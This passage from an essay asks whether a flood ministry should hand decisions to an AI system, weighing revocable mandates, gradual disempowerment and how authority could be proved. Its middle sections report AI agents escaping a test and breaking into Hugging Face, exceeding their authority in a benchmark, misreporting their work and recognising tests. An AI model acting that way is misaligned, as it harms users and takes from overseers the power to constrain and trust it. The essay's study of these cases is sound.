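Deference can therefore mean different things. If the minister defers case by case, she keeps the authority to decide and follows the system because the evidence supports doing so in that case. If parliament delegates within a revocable mandate, the system settles a defined class of questions until parliament withdraws the power, and the legislators who granted the mandate can answer for granting and renewing it. If the power is transferred irreversibly, accountability loses most of its point, because a committee that found a fault could not correct it.

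Even a cautious believer in the system should usually pay to keep a transfer reversible. Suppose that handing over flood planning would gain the country £10 million a year if the system is as good as it seems, which has a 90% chance, and lose £50 million a year if it has a hidden flaw. Ignoring discounting, an irreversible transfer is worth on average, over 50 years,

(0.9 × £10m × 50) − (0.1 × £50m × 50) = £200 million

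Now suppose the ministry spends £1 million a year on staff who could take over again, and that it would notice the flaw after five years. The average rises to £375 million (£450 million − £25 million − £50 million). But if the flaw took 40 years to notice, the two arrangements would be worth the same. The power to revoke loses its value when mistakes stay hidden for decades, as they can in a sea-level projection.

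Revoking a mandate also doesn't undo what the system did under it. If the system had the wrong barrier built, Parliament could dismiss the system but would still have the barrier. Tomašev and colleagues contrast sending an email, which nobody can undo, with drafting one. Similarly, the flood system might draft the construction contract but never sign it.

They also borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where large differences in rank or experience can stop people from speaking up and cause accidents. They apply it to AI agents, but it could affect officials too. A young hydrologist who doubts a system that has been right for ten years may well keep her doubts to herself. The minister would still formally decide in each case whether to defer to the system, but she would hear fewer and fewer reasons not to.

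### Can people take the decision back?

A legal right to revoke is of little use if nobody can exercise it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of economies and governments without any AI system seizing power. Institutions serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have needed people to work, pay taxes, staff the police and comply with the law. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore them. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other governments might become like those states while still holding elections.

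One of their mechanisms, anticipatory disinvestment, applies to the flood ministry. If people expect software to take over hydrology, fewer students will train in it and the ministry will hire fewer hydrologists, even before the software can do the whole job. Officials may then need other AI systems to check the first one. Competition makes this reliance on AI hard to resist, because companies and countries that keep slow human checks may lose to those that don't. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of that profit on influencing politicians. By 2060, parliament might still have the right to switch off the flood system, but there might be nobody left who could forecast a storm surge without it.

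Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as developing by itself and people as passive. He argues that they include feedback that reinforces the decline but omit feedback that would slow it, such as political conflict and organised resistance. He compares technology to a door that people open and then choose whether to walk through. Fear of powerful AI could also change society before such AI arrives, just as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money.

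He is right that the decline isn't inevitable, but a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution and argue that AI would weaken all of them. Recent events partly support him. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that can act for itself, for example by running programs or sending email.) Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report based largely on unnamed sources, describes how several American banks reacted. They limited what their own agents could reach and how long the agents could work, and put passwords and activity records beyond the agents' control. Some also made plans to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down.

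But the banks were reacting to a sudden break-in that made headlines. A ministry that gradually stops training hydrologists causes no similar shock. It could copy the banks' backup plans by running without its AI system for a month each year. If officials couldn't produce a usable forecast during that month, the ministry would know it had already lost the ability to revoke the system's role.

### Do AI systems stay within their mandate?

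A revocable mandate works only if the system stays within its permissions and reports truthfully on what it did. These skills are separate from judging consequences well. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within their permissions. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the user's request, what would count as finishing it, and which actions would go beyond it. In one, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent found the fix, but it also posted the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

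The researchers ran every task with four language models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one set-up using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3. The tasks came from known cases of overstepping, and the researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so these rates don't show how often agents overstep in everyday use.

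Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort, so more reasoning made almost no difference. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a ministry couldn't solve the problem just by keeping attackers out. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. Consulting may not have caused the difference, because agents that ask may be more careful anyway. If it did, reducing overstepping this way would take up more of the minister's time.

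Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports similar behaviour in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, where agents from both companies took unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back in internal tests. It also sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing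 complex tasks, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits. A ministry therefore can't assume that a more capable system is safer to give a mandate to.

The decision to shelve the model also shows that a developer can still reject a model. Results for later models are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety report on two of them, appeared on 17 November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's figures that GPT-6.2 followed instructions in especially difficult prompts 78.1% of the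 time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6. That is a real improvement, but a system can do everything its user asked and also do something the user never authorised.

California is suing OpenAI over its agents' behaviour. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, the state alleges that the company admitted to at least 80 cases in which agents acted outside their limits. OpenAI disputes the state's account, and no court has ruled on the claims. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel has defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. People can't give such a system a mandate they can revoke, however well it forecasts.

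Much of this evidence concerns agents that can use computers, and a flood model that only produces a ranking has far fewer ways to act beyond its authority. The risk grows if the ministry also lets the system order surveys, move maintenance money or close the gates. Incomplete reporting matters even for a system that only advises. If the system has data showing that half the tide gauges have failed and leaves this out of its summary, the minister will trust the ranking more than she should.

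### What would count as proof?

To test whether a system has better long-range judgment, the ministry would need to compare it with a team of officials who use the same system as an adviser, since that is the realistic alternative to deference. Showing that the system outperforms one busy minister would prove little. The comparison with a team could favour deference, because in the pooled experiments on human and AI combinations, people often worsened the results of a system that was better than they were alone.

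Finding enough decisions to compare is a harder problem. Suppose officials choose correctly 60% of the time and the system 70% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need both to judge about 360 independent decisions. No country builds that many such barriers, and comparing the results would take a century.

Suppliers keep replacing their systems, so the ministry would also need evidence that its supplier's methods keep producing good ones. It would also need to know that the systems behave as well in use as they do in tests, which is becoming harder to establish. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did.

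The ministry could more realistically seek partial proof. It could have several systems and several teams of officials record forecasts and recommendations for one, two, five and ten years ahead, with an outside body keeping and scoring the records. If a system's lead held steady over longer periods, that would be some reason to expect it to continue, but the ministry should not extrapolate a shrinking lead to 2100. Parliament could then extend the mandate only as far as the record reaches. For example, a system with a good ten-year record might set the order of repairs along the river walls, because officials could usually spot and correct a mistake there within about ten years.

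Records of this kind could support a system's claim to authority, in Raz's sense, over surge heights, repair schedules and perhaps costs. They couldn't support a claim to authority over the choice between the port and the village, because no later measurement will show how much weight the village should have been given. Even if the port thrived for a century, as the system predicted, the villagers could still reasonably say that the system had made the wrong choice.
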